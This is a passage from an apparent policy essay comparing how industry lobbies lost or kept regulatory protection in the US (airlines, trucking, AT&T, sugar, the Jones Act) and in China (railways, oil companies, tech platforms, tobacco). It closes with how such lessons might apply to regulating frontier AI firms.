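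Export controls are a particularly unaccountable tool for this job. Congress wrote them for goods and technology that might help foreign enemies, and it exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual public notice requirements and most court review. China's leaders can coerce companies with far fewer constraints, but an American company that loses its main product overnight also has little practical protection. It has a commercial reason not to sue, too, because the same department may decide what happens to its next model.

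Powers like these could increase lobbying. If a new model earns $50 million a day, a 30-day delay costs the company $1.5 billion, hundreds of times what Anthropic spends on federal lobbying in a quarter. Every lab would then have a strong motive to please the officials who can cause or lift a delay, and a lab with allies in the White House could get its own models through while rivals wait. This would be the control over entry that Stigler described, even though no law mentions it.

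A legal power to delay a release would be safer than an informal one if Congress attached conditions. Congress could require the government to publish its criteria in advance and give the company written reasons. A delay could end automatically after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it. Some reasons would reveal how to misuse a model, so the judge might have to read them in private, as American courts do with classified evidence. Congress could also keep the institute that tests models separate from the officials who decide on releases, and protect its director from dismissal over a test result. If the institute had to publish at least a summary of its findings, outsiders could see when a decision went against the evidence.

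## Why these lobbies lost, and why others did not

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, and AT&T agreed to its break-up in 1982. Defeats so close together suggest a common cause, and scholars have disagreed about it ever since.

### Ideas or shrinking profits

In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) argued that ideas and political leadership explained how a diffuse public interest beat industries and unions that wanted to keep regulation, and why the commissions led the change instead of obstructing it. By the end of the 1970s, they wrote, "elite opinion converged in support of reform" (quoted in Notice & Comment). Inflation helped because politicians needed a response to it and had no time to invent one. They wrote that "events occur too fast and ideas mature too slowly" (quoted by the Hoover Institution).

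Peltzman defended the rival view that politicians protect an industry in return for its support, so a protective rule should disappear once its beneficiaries gain too little from it. *Summary of the Papers* (Baily 1989) describes how Peltzman tested this industry by industry. The theory fits airlines, where regulation was worth about 10 per cent of revenue to the companies and their employees until the late 1960s, when competition in flight frequency eliminated the gain. It also fits railroads, which asked Congress to lift regulation because it had become a burden by the early 1970s. It does not fit trucking, where unionised drivers earned a premium of more than 30 per cent that was still growing. For long-distance telephone calls, Peltzman preferred the older theory that regulation exists to correct market failures, since microwave links had made competition possible and removed the reason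 for a monopoly.

Roger Noll and Michael Levine, who discussed the paper, replied that the airlines' gains from regulation were rising when deregulation came. The two sides may be describing different years, since airlines earned less than manufacturers in the early 1970s, as McDonnell notes, but their profits had recovered by 1978. Poor returns can explain why United broke with the other airlines in 1975 better than they explain the vote three years later. Low profits also do not determine whether an industry will push for more regulation or less. The Civil Aeronautics Board first responded to them with more protection, and it took the economists' research to persuade officials that the protection was the problem.

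In *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, Crandall (1986) argues, in a variant of Peltzman's argument, that Congress removed controls only where owners had little to lose. Owners lost perhaps 400 million dollars in trucking and a negligible amount in airlines. Congress left television alone, where the value of stations' protected profits exceeded the cost of replacing all their equipment. The argument is weakest on labour. The Interstate Commerce Commission predicted in 1980 that deregulation would cut truckers' wages by 21 per cent within five years, and Congress passed the law anyway. Crandall answers that unions had been losing strength since the 1950s and had little influence left. That may be true, but it explains the outcome by the unions' weakness rather than by how much their members stood to lose.

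### New interests and chain reactions

Kearney and Merrill accept Derthick and Quirk's account of airlines and trucking but think it covers only the first wave of reform. They doubt that technology did much to bring about reform. Railroads ran on the same kind of track before and after deregulation. Even in long-distance calls, the industry had moved from microwave links to fibre-optic cable by the time the market opened, and cable tends towards monopoly again.

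Kearney and Merrill argue that without companies and large customers that stood to gain from reform, the old interests would probably have regained their influence once the initial enthusiasm faded. The independent power producers created by the 1978 electricity law were one such group of companies. Noll (1996), in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, describes a case that this argument doesn't fully explain. Companies and business customers who wanted competition in local telephone service in the 1980s were stronger and more numerous than those who had wanted it in long-distance service in the 1960s, yet the local monopolies held out for much longer.

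Reform in one industry also set off reform in others. Deregulating trucking threatened the railroads, which then pressed harder for their own deregulation. Cheaper natural gas made small power stations profitable, and their owners wanted access to the grid. But this process does not explain why reform began or why it reduced regulation. Kearney and Merrill point out that in the 1930s the same process spread regulation from railroads to trucks and buses.

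None of these theories explains very well why the cigarette makers or the electric holding companies lost. Cigarettes were still highly profitable in 1998, and the holding companies fell after a crash and a federal investigation.

### A test using state banking laws

States deregulated bank branching at different times, so researchers can compare early reformers with late ones. They can't do this for the airlines, because Congress deregulated them for the whole country at once. Most states once restricted a bank's right to open branches, and some allowed it only one office. This gave small banks local monopolies.

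Kroszner and Strahan (1999), in *What Drives Deregulation?*, studied the 39 states that still had such limits in 1970. By 1992, 36 of them had let banks expand across the state by buying other banks. Kroszner and Strahan used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state is to deregulate in a given year if it has not yet done so. They could rewrite their version as

$$\ln T = x'\beta^* + \varepsilon,$$

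where $T$ is the number of years until deregulation, $x$ is a list of the state's characteristics and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation. Each coefficient in $\beta^*$ gives the approximate proportional change in the wait when a characteristic rises by one unit. The coefficient on small banks' share of banking assets was 6.48. A typical difference between states (one standard deviation) was about 0.05, so it lengthened the wait by roughly 30 per cent, or 4.7 years on an average of 15.8.

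| A rise of one standard deviation in | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|
| Small banks' share of banking assets | 4.7 years longer |
| Small banks' financial strength relative to large banks | 2.4 years longer |
| Size of the insurance industry, where banks could sell insurance | 3.5 years longer |
| Share of businesses that were small | about 3 years shorter |
| Democratic control of state government | about 2 years longer |

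The result for small banks' share is the most informative because the theories predict opposite effects. If states reformed to serve the public, those with many protected small banks should have reformed first, since the restrictions did the most damage there, but they reformed last. High interest rates on loans should also have sped up reform, but Kroszner and Strahan found no such effect. The insurance result is weaker because it lost statistical significance once they controlled for regional differences. The small-bank pattern also appeared in the House in 1991, when members from states with a larger small-bank share were less likely to vote for a measure on branching across state lines, which passed 210 to 208.

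The study is the best evidence here that organised interests matter, but it does not refute Derthick and Quirk. It explains the order in which states reformed, but not why almost all of them reformed within two decades when they had left their laws alone since the Depression. Kroszner and Strahan suggest that cash machines, money market funds and computerised credit scoring had made local monopolies less valuable. They concede that a national turn against regulation would produce the same pattern. Ideas and technology may have led the whole country to reform, while local lobbies determined which states reformed last.

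### Two lobbies that survived

Studying only defeated lobbies cannot show why they lost, because lobbies that survived may have faced the same pressures. Two lobbies kept most of their protection through the same period.

The US sugar programme supports growers' prices with government loans, limits how much American processors may sell, and puts high tariffs on imports above a quota. Estimates put its cost to consumers at about 2.4 to 4 billion dollars a year, or roughly 7 to 12 dollars a person. The evidence against it is as easy to see as the evidence from California air fares was, since anyone can compare the American price with the world price.

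The sugar lobby lost once, in 1974, when sugar prices soared and the House refused to renew the old quota law. The law lapsed, but Congress brought back price support in 1977, after world prices fell, and again in 1981, when President Reagan needed southern Democrats' votes for his budget. Import quotas returned in 1982. The House rejected a phase-out of the sugar program by 217 to 208 in 1996 and a milder reform by 278 to 137 in 2018, and in 2025 Congress raised the support price.

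American makers of sweets and soft drinks lobbied against the programme throughout, but the growers stayed united. Cane refiners want cheap imported raw sugar, but a grower-owned group bought the largest of them, Domino, in 2001. Corn syrup producers support the programme because expensive sugar helps them sell a substitute. Even foreign growers have a reason to accept the quotas, since they receive the high American price on whatever they are allowed to ship. No state or city could admit foreign sugar by itself. A trade agreement opened the market to Mexico in 2008, but in 2014 American growers won limits on Mexican sugar through an anti-dumping complaint.

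In 2005 the World Trade Organization ruled against the EU's sugar exports, after complaints from Australia, Brazil and Thailand. The EU then cut its guaranteed price by 36 per cent and compensated farmers for nearly two-thirds of the loss. American sugar growers faced no such ruling. Congress bought out the holders of peanut quotas in 2002 and tobacco quotas in 2004, but it never made sugar growers a buyout offer they would accept.

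The Jones Act, part of a 1920 shipping law, reserves cargo between American ports for ships that are built in American yards, owned by Americans and mostly crewed by them. American-built tankers cost around four times as much as foreign ones. The number of large ocean-going ships that qualify fell from 193 in 2000 to under 100 two decades later, which makes the Act hard to defend as a way to maintain a fleet. By Peltzman's reasoning, the lobby should have weakened as its gains shrank, but it did not. One reason may be that its assets would lose much of their value without the law. Kearney and Merrill note that airlines and truckers could put their equipment to other uses after deregulation. Without the Act, the owner of a $160 million tanker would face competitors who had paid $40 million for theirs.

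Shipyards, shipowners and maritime unions defend the Act together, and make a national security argument that the armed forces have often endorsed. The Act excludes foreign shipowners and shipyards, which have no votes in Congress, and no American challenger like MCI is waiting to enter. Many of the people who pay most live in Puerto Rico, which has no voting member of Congress. The public notices the law mainly after hurricanes. In 2017 the government waived it for Puerto Rico for ten days, and public attention faded soon afterwards. Other protections for shipping also lasted. In 1996, Noll described the Federal Maritime Commission, which oversees international shipping lines, as still "largely untouched" by reform.

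### The cases side by side

In the table, a rival venue is any body outside the lobby's control that could change the policy, including a regulator that turned reformer. Exposure means that internal documents or misconduct became public. The entries are judgements affected by hindsight, because a rival venue is easier to spot once the lobby has lost.

| | Airlines | Truckers | Bell System | Holding companies | Cigarette makers | Sugar growers | Jones Act shipping |
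|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | strong | strong | some | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Industry split or domestic rivals | yes | little | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Rival venue | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | briefly | no |
| Exposure | some | no | some | yes | yes | no | no |
| Compensation | little | no | yes | no | some | no | no |
| Salience | some | low | low | high | high | high in 1974 | brief |
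| Lost a policy it openly fought for | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | in 1974 | no |
| Loss lasted ten years | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no loss |
| Wider influence fell | no | mostly | AT&T only | yes | narrowly | no | no |
| Later recovery | mergers, bailouts | little | mergers | repeal in 2005 | partial | by 1982 | no loss |

Outside evidence was strong in both cases where the lobby survived, so it cannot be enough by itself. The clearest difference is that all five defeated industries faced a rival venue, while the survivors hardly did. Seven cases cannot prove that a rival venue is necessary, and the sugar vote of 1974 shows that public anger can occasionally defeat a lobby without one, though neither the anger nor the defeat lasted.

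### Why some defeats last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to reforms after they pass. Most of the reforms he examined decayed, according to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008). Congress often left them on the books but passed later measures that defeated their purpose, which Patashnik calls smothering. Reforms did best when they changed institutions or the way officials made policy. Airline deregulation, for example, abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had defended the old system. It also drove protected airlines into bankruptcy and brought in new ones that had invested in routes suited to competition.

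The 1990s reforms of federal purchasing, which Kelman helped to lead, won support among officials and attracted new suppliers. But the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still gained more from exposing scandals than from defending flexibility. Patashnik also studied a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the federal health programme for the elderly. Pensioners had to pay premiums at once for benefits that would come later, and their protests led to the expansion's repeal, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

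Patashnik's argument explains much of the table's last row. Sugar growers and the committees that favoured them were still in place after 1974. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforced the 1935 law on holding companies, came to favour its repeal, and the break-up of AT&T left the regional companies free to lobby. By contrast, the trucking commission was gone by 1996, and thousands of new carriers had no reason to want it back.

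### Adding rules before anyone has proved harm

In most of these defeats, the industry lost a rule that protected it or was punished for harm that researchers had already measured. AI laws would often require firms to prevent accidents that have not happened.

Industries do lose fights over new rules. Crandall lists laws that Congress passed between 1970 and 1980 on air and water pollution, workplace safety, toxic chemicals and hazardous waste. Edward Kennedy backed this expansion of regulation and also led the hearings on airline deregulation, and Kearney and Merrill note that he and others saw both as consumer protection. Experts at the time broadly opposed price and entry controls, not regulation in general. But voters could see smog and dirty rivers, which made the pollution laws easier to pass than rules about a risk that is mostly forecast.

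Shrinking profits would not help AI reformers, because AI developers' revenue does not come from a protective rule. The nearest equivalent to shrinking the profits at stake is a requirement that costs firms little more than they already spend. If a testing requirement costs $20 million a year and a lab already spends $18 million on such tests, the requirement adds only $2 million a year to its costs, which gives it less reason to lobby against the rule. The requirement would change little at that lab, but it would keep the lab from cutting back and would bind others that test less.

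Expert opinion would help less with AI than it did with air fares, where economists could simply recommend repeal. Noll argues that economists have had much less success recommending changes to an agency's structure and procedures, because politicians use those details to help their allies. Economists also lost credibility by consulting for interested parties. AI experts face both problems, because they would be recommending new procedures and many of them are employed or funded by the labs. They also disagree about how large the risks are.

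Exposure applies more readily to AI labs, because it concerns what a company knew and what it told the public. A memo showing that managers ignored a failed test would damage a lab even if the model never hurt anyone.

Rival venues could also check AI lobbying despite this difference, except for courts, which mostly act after an injury. Legislatures can act without proof of harm, and local governments have done so before. San Francisco limited smoking at work three years before the US Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease. But smoke annoys people nearby even if it doesn't make them ill, and frontier models give people no similar reason to complain.

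Splits within an industry can help new rules pass. The railroads supported regulating trucks in 1935 because they were already regulated. An AI company bound by European or Californian duties has a similar reason to want its competitors bound.

Whether compensation would work depends on what the firms object to. Governments could pay for safety tests for a tiny fraction of the cost of buying out sugar growers, and would get more independent results, but they could not easily compensate a lab for months of delay.

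Salience is the hardest to arrange, but the harm that creates it need not happen at home or closely match the proposed rule. Senator Estes Kefauver spent years investigating drug prices, and by 1962 his bill was in trouble. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that US regulators had kept off the market, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress soon passed a law requiring companies to prove that drugs are effective as well as safe. Reformers got the law because a bill was ready when the news came. A serious AI accident anywhere could create the same opening, and legislators would probably use whatever text was already available, including the industry's.

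A safety rule passed in this way would face the problem that sank the 1988 Medicare reform, since companies would pay immediately and the benefit would be accidents that don't happen. It would need defenders who gain from it every year. *What Makes Reform Happen?* (Noll and Owen, 1983) describes companies that bitterly opposed environmental laws in the 1960s and later defended them, because the controls by then hindered new competitors. Labs that had paid to comply with an AI law might defend it for the same reason. Congress could limit the harm to competition by requiring regular reviews of the parts that keep newcomers out, though each review would also give the law's opponents another chance to weaken it.

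## How China's one-party state has broken industry lobbies

The American lobbies that lost had opponents who could turn to a court, regulator or city that the industry did not control. China's Communist Party controls the courts, the legislature and the press, so an industry's critics have no independent body to turn to. Even so, the party's leaders have broken several powerful industrial interests, sometimes within weeks. They have been much gentler with the tobacco industry, whose products kill more than a million people in China each year.

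### How companies lobby without elections

Much of Chinese industry began as part of the government. China's three big oil companies grew out of ministries in the 1980s. Downs (2008), in *Business Interest Groups in Chinese Politics*, explains that two of them, China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) and Sinopec, fought to keep the rank of a ministry because it let them ignore lower-ranked bodies, such as the Energy Bureau, which was supposed to coordinate energy policy. The bureau had too few staff, so the companies lent the government their own employees, and Sinopec's helped draft the law on strategic oil reserves because they knew the subject best.

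Political scientists call the wider pattern "fragmented authoritarianism". Brødsgaard's *‘Fragmented authoritarianism’ or ‘integrated fragmentation’?* traces the term to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. One party holds all the power, but it divides authority among ministries, provinces and state companies, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other orders. A policy that affects several of them needs either everyone's agreement or a decision from above. Suppose a new fuel standard needs the consent of five bodies, and each has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is about 17 per cent ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$). Senior leaders can overrule an agency that refuses, but they only have time to settle a few such disputes.

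According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, people from the petroleum industry held 90 per cent of the seats on the committee responsible for China's fuel standards, and a subsidiary of the oil company Sinopec housed its secretariat. Carmakers and environmental officials together had 7 per cent. Reuters' *Politics of pollution* (2013) described how Sinopec and another oil company, CNPC, had thwarted stricter emission standards for diesel trucks and buses. The month it appeared, while Beijing was covered in smog, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a timetable for cleaner fuel. It later let refiners charge more for that fuel.

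Private companies lobby too. The political scientist Scott Kennedy interviewed more than 300 executives, officials and people at business associations for *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005). He found that companies had influenced taxes, technical standards and intellectual property rules, and that their methods depended on their size, ownership and technology. Large state-owned steelmakers lobbied officials directly and had little use for trade associations, many of which were offshoots of the ministries that supervised the industry. Software companies, which were smaller and mostly private, built more active and independent associations. Olson's logic of collective action therefore applies without elections. It may even favour industry more in China, where consumers cannot vote out the government or freely organise against it.

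Local governments often protect the companies that provide their tax revenue. For nearly two decades the central government tried to close China's small independent refineries so that CNPC and Sinopec could take their business. *The Rise of China's Independent Refineries* (Downs 2017) describes how they survived. In 2011 Beijing ordered the closure of every unit that processed 40,000 barrels a day or less. Refiners expanded to get above the limit, and independent capacity in the eastern province of Shandong doubled between 2009 and 2013. One refiner supplied 70 per cent of its county's revenue. When Beijing extended a fuel tax in 2013, Shandong's tax office interpreted it in a way that exempted some of the materials local refiners used. *Environmental Clientelism* (Li and Zhan 2023) reports that private companies have also used contacts with officials to survive environmental crackdowns,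 lobbying them both directly and through business associations.

Much of this depends on personal ties. The party appoints the heads of the largest state companies, and some of them go on to govern provinces or run ministries. An executive with a patron in the leadership can survive events that would end other careers. After a gas well explosion killed 243 people in 2003, Zhou Yongkang, a former head of CNPC who had become minister of public security, lobbied for the company's general manager to keep his job.

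### The Ministry of Railways

China's Ministry of Railways both ran the trains and regulated them. In *Is Railway Reform Finally On Track?*, the Chinese editor Hu Shuli writes that an early attempt to separate the two roles stopped when Liu Zhijun became minister in 2003. Liu promised rapid expansion, and annual railway investment rose from 69 billion yuan in 2003 to 623 billion in 2009.

In 2008 the government created a larger transport ministry, which many observers expected to absorb the railways. It did not, probably because interested groups objected, according to *The Ouster of China's Railways Minister* (2011), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE. *Railway Sector in China* (Yu, 2013) notes that the armed forces also resisted reform because they rely on the railways.

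By the end of 2009 the railway ministry owed about 1.3 trillion yuan, and much of the risk fell on state banks and local governments. State companies that had profited when Beijing opened other industries complained that the ministry kept them out of railways. In February 2011 the party's discipline commission removed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, for "severe violation of discipline", the usual phrase for corruption.

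Five months later, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou and killed 40 people. Workers buried part of the wreckage at the site, and passengers and journalists spread the news online faster than censors could delete it. Beijing Review's *Design Flaws, Mismanagement Blamed for Train Crash* (2011) reported that a State Council investigation blamed flaws in the train control system and a poor emergency response, and that the government punished 54 officials.

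In March 2013 the State Council asked the national legislature to abolish the railway ministry, and the legislature agreed. A new State Railway Administration, under the transport ministry, took over regulation, and a new state company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains. The South China Morning Post's *Plan to break up China's Ministry of Railways has met 'no resistance'* reported that the last minister, Sheng Guangzu, had already supported the change. He then became head of the new company. In July a court gave his predecessor as minister, Liu Zhijun, a suspended death sentence.

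Debt and corruption seem to have started the process, since the party removed Liu before the crash. The crash then made the ministry very hard to defend, and the change of national leaders in 2012 and 2013 was a convenient time to reorganise it.

Yu warned that the company might become a "mini-MOR", a smaller version of the old Ministry of Railways, because it kept an absolute monopoly. Its revenue was just over 1 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China Railway's transport revenue tops 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2026). Chinascope, citing the newspaper *Ming Pao*, puts its total debt at 6.2 trillion yuan. In RANE's *China* (2013), analysts thought Beijing would probably favour freight lines over high-speed ones. But 2,862 of the 3,109 kilometres of line China opened in 2025, or 92 per cent, were high-speed. The policy that Liu had championed survived both him and his ministry, though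 this does not prove lobbying, since the leadership likes high-speed rail too.

### Zhou Yongkang and the oil companies

State companies could put strong pressure on the Chinese government, as the oil companies CNPC and Sinopec did in 2005. World crude prices rose by 50 per cent, but the government let petrol and diesel prices rise by only 20 per cent. The two companies exported fuel instead of selling it at home, and parts of southern China ran short. In 2006 the government raised fuel prices twice, and it gave Sinopec subsidies of 1.2 billion dollars for 2005 and 640 million for 2006.

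The oil industry's most powerful patron was Zhou Yongkang, who worked in it for more than thirty years and ran CNPC from 1996 to 1998. From 2007 to 2012 he oversaw domestic security as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. His protégé Jiang Jiemin later ran CNPC. A source told Reuters, in an article that The Christian Science Monitor published as *Xi Jinping*, that Jiang approved refineries in several provinces to win local leaders' loyalty to Zhou.

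Soon after Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012, investigators began detaining Zhou's associates, starting in Sichuan province, which Zhou had once run. In the last week of August 2013 the discipline commission announced investigations of four CNPC executives, and on 1 September it named Jiang, who by then headed the agency that owns the largest state companies. The party announced on 29 July 2014 that it was investigating Zhou himself, according to ChinaFile's *His Start in Oil Fuelled Zhou’s Rise to Top Cop*. A court sentenced him to life in prison in June 2015 after a closed trial.

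Shortly after the first arrests, Brookings' *Tiger Hunt in China's Oil Patch* suggested that Xi might have wanted to punish corruption, weaken companies that would oppose economic reform, or destroy Zhou. It favoured corruption as the simplest explanation, partly because nobody yet knew whether the investigators would reach Zhou. Once they did, destroying him became a much more plausible motive. If that was the main motive, the oil companies lost influence largely as a side effect of a power struggle.

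The clearest effect on policy was on crude oil, which only a handful of state companies could import. In October 2013 the National Energy Administration, with the finance ministry's support, proposed giving independent refineries a share of imports. The oil companies and some planning officials fought the proposal, and it failed, even though Jiang and the four CNPC executives were already under investigation.

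In February 2015 the government announced import quotas for independent refineries that closed old units and made cleaner fuel. By the end of 2016, 19 refineries had quotas totalling 1.48 million barrels a day, more than Spain's net imports. Downs argues that the state oil companies gave way because executives who resisted might attract investigators. The timing fits, since by early 2015 the authorities had arrested dozens of managers and begun inspecting the companies as a whole. But Shandong's governor had also lobbied the State Council repeatedly for the quotas, and Xi wanted the state companies to face some competition.

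A larger loss followed in December 2019, when the government created PipeChina to take over the companies' main pipelines. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *PipeChina and Restructuring China's Natural Gas Market* calls this the most ambitious reform of the industry in more than 20 years. The companies received compensation. According to Caixin Global's *PipeChina’s Vast Acquisition of Energy Infrastructure Worth Hundreds of Billions of Yuan* (2020), Sinopec got 52.6 billion yuan in cash and a 14 per cent stake. The three companies together kept almost 47 per cent of PipeChina.

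The independent refineries lost some of their advantage in 2021, when the government taxed several of the cheap materials they used. PE Media Network's *China's independent refiners reel from tax blow* attributes the tax to the established refiners' political influence.

### The platform companies, 2020 to 2022

The next targets were private companies. Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, planned to sell about 34 billion dollars of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would then have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October 2020 Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On 2 November four agencies summoned him, and regulators published draft rules on online lending. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale.

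The draft rules dealt with a real problem. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, but banks and other investors had put up nearly all the money, so they would bear most of the losses. The rules required an online lender to provide at least 30 per cent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. If Ant had supplied 2 per cent of the money and the requirement had covered every loan, its share would have risen from 34 billion yuan to 510 billion. Regulators could have published the draft months earlier, but they published it three days before the listing, which suggests that Ma's speech, or the leaders' reaction to it, decided the timing.

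In December 2020 the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma also founded, over its practice of forcing merchants not to sell on rival sites. In April 2021 the regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about 2.8 billion dollars), 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China. The case took less than four months, whereas the US government's suit against AT&T took more than seven years. Alibaba thanked the regulators and did not appeal.

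The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, and within days the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. In July the party and the State Council banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects. They wanted to reduce the pressure on pupils and make raising children cheaper. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people, and its market value fell by about 90 per cent.

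The retreat began in March 2022, after technology shares had plunged and the economy had slowed. A State Council committee promised to finish correcting the platforms soon. Fines for Didi in 2022 and Ant in 2023 closed the largest remaining cases. In February 2025, when the leadership wanted private companies to develop AI, Xi held a televised meeting with entrepreneurs, including Ma.

### Zhang's cycle and its critics

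Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) gives the fullest explanation of these swings, a model she calls the "dynamic pyramid", which has three features: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Leaders at the top depend on regulators for information, and regulators depend on leaders for promotion. While the leaders want growth, regulators take a risk by obstructing successful companies, so problems build up. Once the leaders show alarm, no agency wants to look lenient, and several rush to act at once. Eventually the damage prompts the leaders to order a retreat. In an interview reproduced in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes "repeated cycles of policy easing and tightening".

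Guarini Global's *High Wire* notes that many Western experts instead saw the campaign as an assault on private business. If they were right, we would expect China's leaders to have kept up the pressure. The leaders eased it within two years, which favours Zhang's view.

Zhang's theory also fits a later episode. In December 2023 China's video game regulator published draft limits on players' spending, and Tencent and NetEase lost tens of billions of dollars in market value in a day. The government reportedly removed the official responsible, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website. The theory explains both the regulator's overreach and the quick reversal, which would have been unlikely in an assault on private business.

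The critics can point to changes that were not reversed. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. State funds took small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The tutoring ban formally remained in place. Zhang herself concludes that the private sector retreated, the state advanced, and investors moved from consumer internet companies to hard technology. Like many theories of cycles, hers also fits almost any sequence of strictness and leniency unless it predicts when the next turn will come. It explains the haste and excess of the crackdown better than it explains why the party kept more control after each retreat.

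### The tobacco monopoly

The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration licenses tobacco growing, manufacture and sale. The China National Tobacco Corporation makes nearly all the country's cigarettes. They are one organisation with two names and the same chief. The old railway ministry had a similar arrangement, but the railways owed the state money, while the tobacco industry handed over about 1.54 trillion yuan in taxes and profits in 2024, equal to roughly 7 per cent of government revenue.

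China joined the WHO's tobacco treaty in 2005, then put the tobacco monopoly on the committee that carried out the treaty. The ministry that supervised the monopoly led the committee until 2018, when the health authorities took over. Cigarette packets still carry text warnings without pictures. In 2014 health officials drafted a national ban on smoking in indoor public places. It never became law, though Beijing, Shanghai and other cities passed their own bans. In a chapter of *Chinese politics as fragmented authoritarianism*, Jiwei Qian links the weakness of tobacco control to "bureaucratic noncompliance".

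The tobacco monopoly does not win every policy dispute. In 2015 the government raised the wholesale tax on cigarettes, and sales fell for two years before recovering. But the higher tax also brought the state more money, at least in the short run, so health officials and the finance ministry both wanted it. In 2021 the State Council put e-cigarettes under the monopoly's authority, giving it the power to grant or refuse licences to its newest competitors.

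The monopoly also kept its powers after the party purged Ling Chengxing, who had headed it until 2018. The party announced an investigation of him in October 2023 and later expelled him.

### Who can start the process

China's leaders moved against industries that threatened something they wanted. The railway ministry's debts endangered state banks, and a fatal train accident embarrassed the government. The oil companies were the power base of a possible rival to Xi. Ant was building up financial risk while its founder mocked the regulators. China's leaders have spared the tobacco industry, though it kills far more people than the railways did, because the deaths come slowly and it brings in revenue every year.

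Outsiders can supply evidence and arguments, but they cannot force a decision. In 2004, environmental officials, journalists and campaigners publicised the damage that 13 planned dams on the Nu River were likely to cause. Their campaign succeeded because Premier Wen Jiabao agreed with it and suspended the plans. No Chinese court would let plaintiffs force the tobacco monopoly to open its files, as Minnesota forced the cigarette makers to do. A rival like MCI could not have kept suing for years. Scandals reach the public only while the censors allow it, as happened after Wenzhou.

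China's leaders have their own reasons to hesitate before taking power from industry lobbies. Hu Xingdou, an economist quoted in International Business Times' *China's push for rail reform could be dead in its tracks*, argued that the government depends on the support of entrenched interest groups instead of votes, so stripping them of power weakens its own base. This helps explain why purges usually remove people but leave the organisation intact. Xi could replace CNPC's managers with loyal ones, but he still needed CNPC to supply oil.

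Acting quickly also leaves less time for scrutiny. American airlines had years to argue against deregulation at hearings, but China's tutoring companies had no comparable chance to object, and nobody outside the leadership could check whether a ban would reduce parents' spending or merely move lessons into private homes, as it often did. Because the leaders can act at their own discretion, companies also have a strong reason to cultivate people close to them, which helps networks like Zhou's to form.

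### The three tests

Companies in China mostly resist in private, so it is hard to establish whether a lobby openly fought for a policy. The entries below rely on accounts by researchers and reporters.

| | Railway ministry | State oil companies | Platform companies | Tobacco monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a policy it openly fought for | yes, though it had stopped fighting by 2013 | yes, on crude imports | only in part, since they hardly resisted | no |
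| Loss lasted ten years | yes | yes, with some erosion | too early to say | no loss |
| Wider influence fell | little | somewhat | yes, then partly recovered | no |

None of the four clearly passes all three tests. Zhou's personal network of patrons and protégés does, but it is not an industry, and the oil companies still dominate their market without him.

Patashnik's explanation of why some reforms last applies here too. China abolished the railway ministry but kept the monopoly, so nobody gained a business reason to defend the reform, whereas new airlines in the United States did. The 2015 import quotas are the main exception, because they created refiners who would lose money if the state companies got their old privilege back. Those refiners survived the 2021 tax on their materials, and provincial governments lobbied for them.

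## Frontier AI firms and the Chinese party-state

China's AI companies bring the state far less revenue than cigarettes do, but the leadership is counting on AI to drive growth over the next decade. Chatbots can also produce text the party forbids. Officials therefore have strong reasons both to indulge these companies and to control them.

### Who writes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the drafting of most binding rules on AI. It shares its staff with a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and its main concern has been what people can read online. The industry and public security ministries usually co-sign its rules. The science ministry has worked on research ethics, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, has gained influence since 2023.

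China's top leaders set the direction of AI regulation but seldom decide its content. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, followed the wording of two early regulations to its sources and found that mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and company researchers had supplied much of it. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms endangered riders. After a public outcry, regulators added protections for such workers to a rule originally meant to censor news feeds.

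Companies influenced the second regulation, on deepfakes. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) credits the internet company Tencent with popularising "deep synthesis", a blander term that regulators adopted. This small victory may have backfired, because the new term covered AI-generated text, images and sound in general.

### How companies reach officials

Much of the detail is in technical standards, many of which come from TC260, a committee under the CAC. Companies sit on its working groups, but outsiders can rarely tell which member proposed a clause. A separate industry alliance collects safety practices from cloud providers, and 13 companies have signed its commitments on AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

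AI companies could also gain influence through local governments. From 2019 the science ministry named cities as AI pilot zones, where officials could try out policies, and cities competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. Some cities also became shareholders. In March 2025 the model developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Shandong protected its oil refineries because it needed their taxes, and a city that owns part of an AI company has a similar motive to protect it. Nobody seems to have documented a case of a city doing so.

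A few founders meet China's top leaders in person. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs a month later. What he asked for, if anything, is not public.

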